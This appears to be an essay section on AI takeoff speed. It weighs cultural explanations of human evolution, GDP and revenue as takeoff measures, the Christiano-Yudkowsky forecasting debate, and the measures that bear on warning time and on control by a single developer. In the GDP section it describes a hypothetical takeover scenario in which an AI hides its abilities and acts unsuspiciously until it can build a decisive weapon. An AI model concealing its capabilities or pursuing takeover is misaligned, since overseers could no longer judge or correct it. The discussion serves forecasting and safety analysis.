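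### If culture explains the human rise

AI Impacts is unsure whether humans succeeded because of vastly better individual minds or because of vastly better group intelligence, which innovations such as language made possible. If the group explanation is right, the human measure that matters is the stock of shared knowledge. This explanation fits the experiments in which toddlers beat chimpanzees mainly on social tasks, and the long delay between the appearance of modern-sized brains and the start of farming.

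The consequences for AI depend on what corresponds to that stock, and one candidate is the knowledge a system can learn from. Early hominins had little culture to learn from, so they gained little from being good at learning it, and because they were bad at learning it, little culture built up. Language models, by contrast, learn from an enormous body of existing text, and developers have always had a reason to make them good at using it. On this view AI shouldn't repeat the human rise, because AI began with most of the knowledge that people took so long to accumulate.

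This assumes that writing contains most of what people teach one another, and that a model can apply what it has read. Evidence from current systems only partly supports this. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores much higher on difficult academic questions than on freelance projects. The two scores aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that written knowledge isn't enough for some ordinary work.

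A related argument is that human abilities could take off without any sudden improvement in the brain once culture preserved more of what each generation learned. If a brain adjusts itself once a second, it makes about 800 million adjustments over a generation of 25 years, while natural selection changes the species by a single step. Without culture, nearly everything an animal has learned disappears when it dies. If culture saved just one adjustment in a million, the species would gain about 800 steps from learning for each step of biological evolution.

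AI developers don't waste learning on that scale. They put most of the computing for a new model into one large training run, instead of training millions of small models and discarding them. If ending waste on that scale made the human rise so fast, the third premise fails, because AI training has no comparable waste to eliminate.

The argument is convincing about training but weaker about use, because copies of a model don't automatically share what they learn while in use. Better memory handling greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games. That is far from culture, but it shows that the way people run a system can make it lose useful information. A reliable way to pool what millions of copies learn might let AI advance through culture as humans did, though probably less dramatically, because the copies already start with a large share of human knowledge.

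AI could also take off for reasons that had no equivalent in human evolution. People have never been able to redesign their own brains, whereas AI systems can help to design their successors. Growth might be very fast as a result, but the evidence for that would have to come from AI research, not from fossils or comparisons with chimpanzees.

### GDP as a measure of takeoff

Christiano defines a slow takeoff in terms of world output, which currently grows by a little under 3% a year and so doubles about every 25 years. He expects a four-year doubling, which would mean growth of 19% a year, to come before any one-year doubling. He reasons that a slightly worse version of any transformative AI should exist earlier and already be extremely valuable.

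In Yudkowsky's main scenario, by contrast, the economy keeps growing by about 5% a year until an AI system suddenly kills everyone. He thinks laws and bureaucracy will keep most of AI's benefits out of the economy until then. For example, designing a vaccine can take a day, but getting permission to sell it takes years, so faster design would add little to output. An AI system trying to take over could also hide its abilities. The Astral Codex Ten article describes one whose IQ starts at 200, doubles every six months, and must reach 800 before it can build a decisive weapon. Its best strategy would be to do nothing suspicious for a year. Kokotajlo has likewise argued that people may lose control before AI's effects appear in GDP.

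Christiano replies that useful systems show up in output early. He argues that if a system that could end the world might appear from nowhere, then products worth $100 billion a year should sometimes appear from nowhere too. Yudkowsky suggests the Wright brothers' first aircraft as a prototype that appeared outside the main areas of investment. In a follow-up discussion with Ngo and colleagues, Christiano answers that such an aircraft had to become much better before it was important, and that flying became more like an industry as aircraft improved.

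GDP would be a poor early warning even if Christiano is right. Suppose AI makes up 0.1% of world output and triples every year, while the rest of the economy grows by 3%.

| Year | AI output (whole economy in year 0 = 100) | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 3.2% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 3.6% |
| 3 | 2.7 | 4.7% |
| 4 | 8.1 | 7.8% |
| 5 | 24.3 | 16.2% |

AI grows at the same rate throughout, but for the first two years total growth would be hard to distinguish from that of an ordinary good year. Christiano points out a similar effect in the pace of AI research. When a fast-growing contribution from AI overtakes a slower-growing human one, the growth rate of the total changes quite quickly. AI revenue would show the same trend years earlier than GDP.

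In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed the future of Codex, OpenAI's early programming model. Christiano guessed that its revenue would quickly reach less than $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap within two. AI revenue as a whole has since grown much faster than Christiano's guess for Codex, but without an obvious jump. That growth fits Christiano's general picture better than it fits a sudden leap from no value to enormous value. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because his confident predictions are about what happens after AI passes a critical threshold.

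Christiano and Yudkowsky also looked for a prediction they could bet on. Christiano thought the world economy would very likely grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe, while Yudkowsky thought such growth would be hard to achieve. But Yudkowsky could win a bet on this only if the world ended first.

### Which measure fits which decision

The Astral Codex Ten article explains why people care which side is right. In a slow takeoff, people will see that something enormous is happening before the situation becomes desperate, so they will have time to test weaker systems and persuade governments. But many companies and states will be involved, and none of them will control the outcome. In a fast takeoff, there will be little warning, and whoever builds the first powerful system may control what happens next. So the slower the takeoff someone expects, the more they should work on influencing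 governments and companies, and the less on solving every technical problem in advance.

Speed of warning and control by one actor are separate questions, however, and they call for different measures.

The best measures for warning time are what individual AI systems can do, especially on dangerous tasks, and how much of AI research they carry out, because effects on the world come too late. The Astral Codex Ten article imagines an AI system whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year it rises from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper in a minor journal, and in the year it rises from 66 to 200, society changes completely. The proportional gain is the same in both years, so someone tracking ability could see the second rise coming, but someone waiting for large effects could not. The human counterpart is cognitive ability, the only measure without a record through time, so human origins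 help least with the question of warning time.

Whether one developer can get far ahead depends on how quickly rivals can copy its advances. A comment below *Surprised by Brains* points out that chimpanzees couldn't acquire the useful mutations of early humans, because species rarely exchange genes. Among people, innovations spread through imitation and communication, which limits the advantage of whoever has them first. Recent results suggest that rival AI companies are more like neighbouring societies than separate species, since the best score on ARC-AGI-3 passed from Anthropic to OpenAI in about six weeks. But another comment objects that nobody could simply borrow an improved thinking process from an AI that had redesigned itself. A company that kept such a system secret might get far ahead, and its rivals' past success at catching up would then be a poor guide to whether they could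 do it again.

GDP, revenue and employment are the right measures of economic disruption because they capture it directly. Even a sudden gain in AI ability might cause little disruption if businesses took years to adopt it. The closest counterparts in human history are the growth in population and output after farming and industry began, long after modern brains had evolved.

Some arguments from evolution don't depend on speed. The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book treats the speed of takeoff as secondary and relies on how far human abilities exceed those of other species. A wide gap could be dangerous for the weaker side however long it took to develop, so evidence that human evolution was gradual would not refute this argument.

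Evolution can also be a reason to treat a long run of human progress as weaker evidence of a good future than it seems. People fed chickens, protected them and bred them in growing numbers, so by some measures chickens benefited from human success for thousands of years. The economic growth that came with that success later made factory farming possible. People might likewise become richer and more numerous until AI replaced them. This argument measures progress by population and welfare, which eventually moved in opposite directions for chickens.
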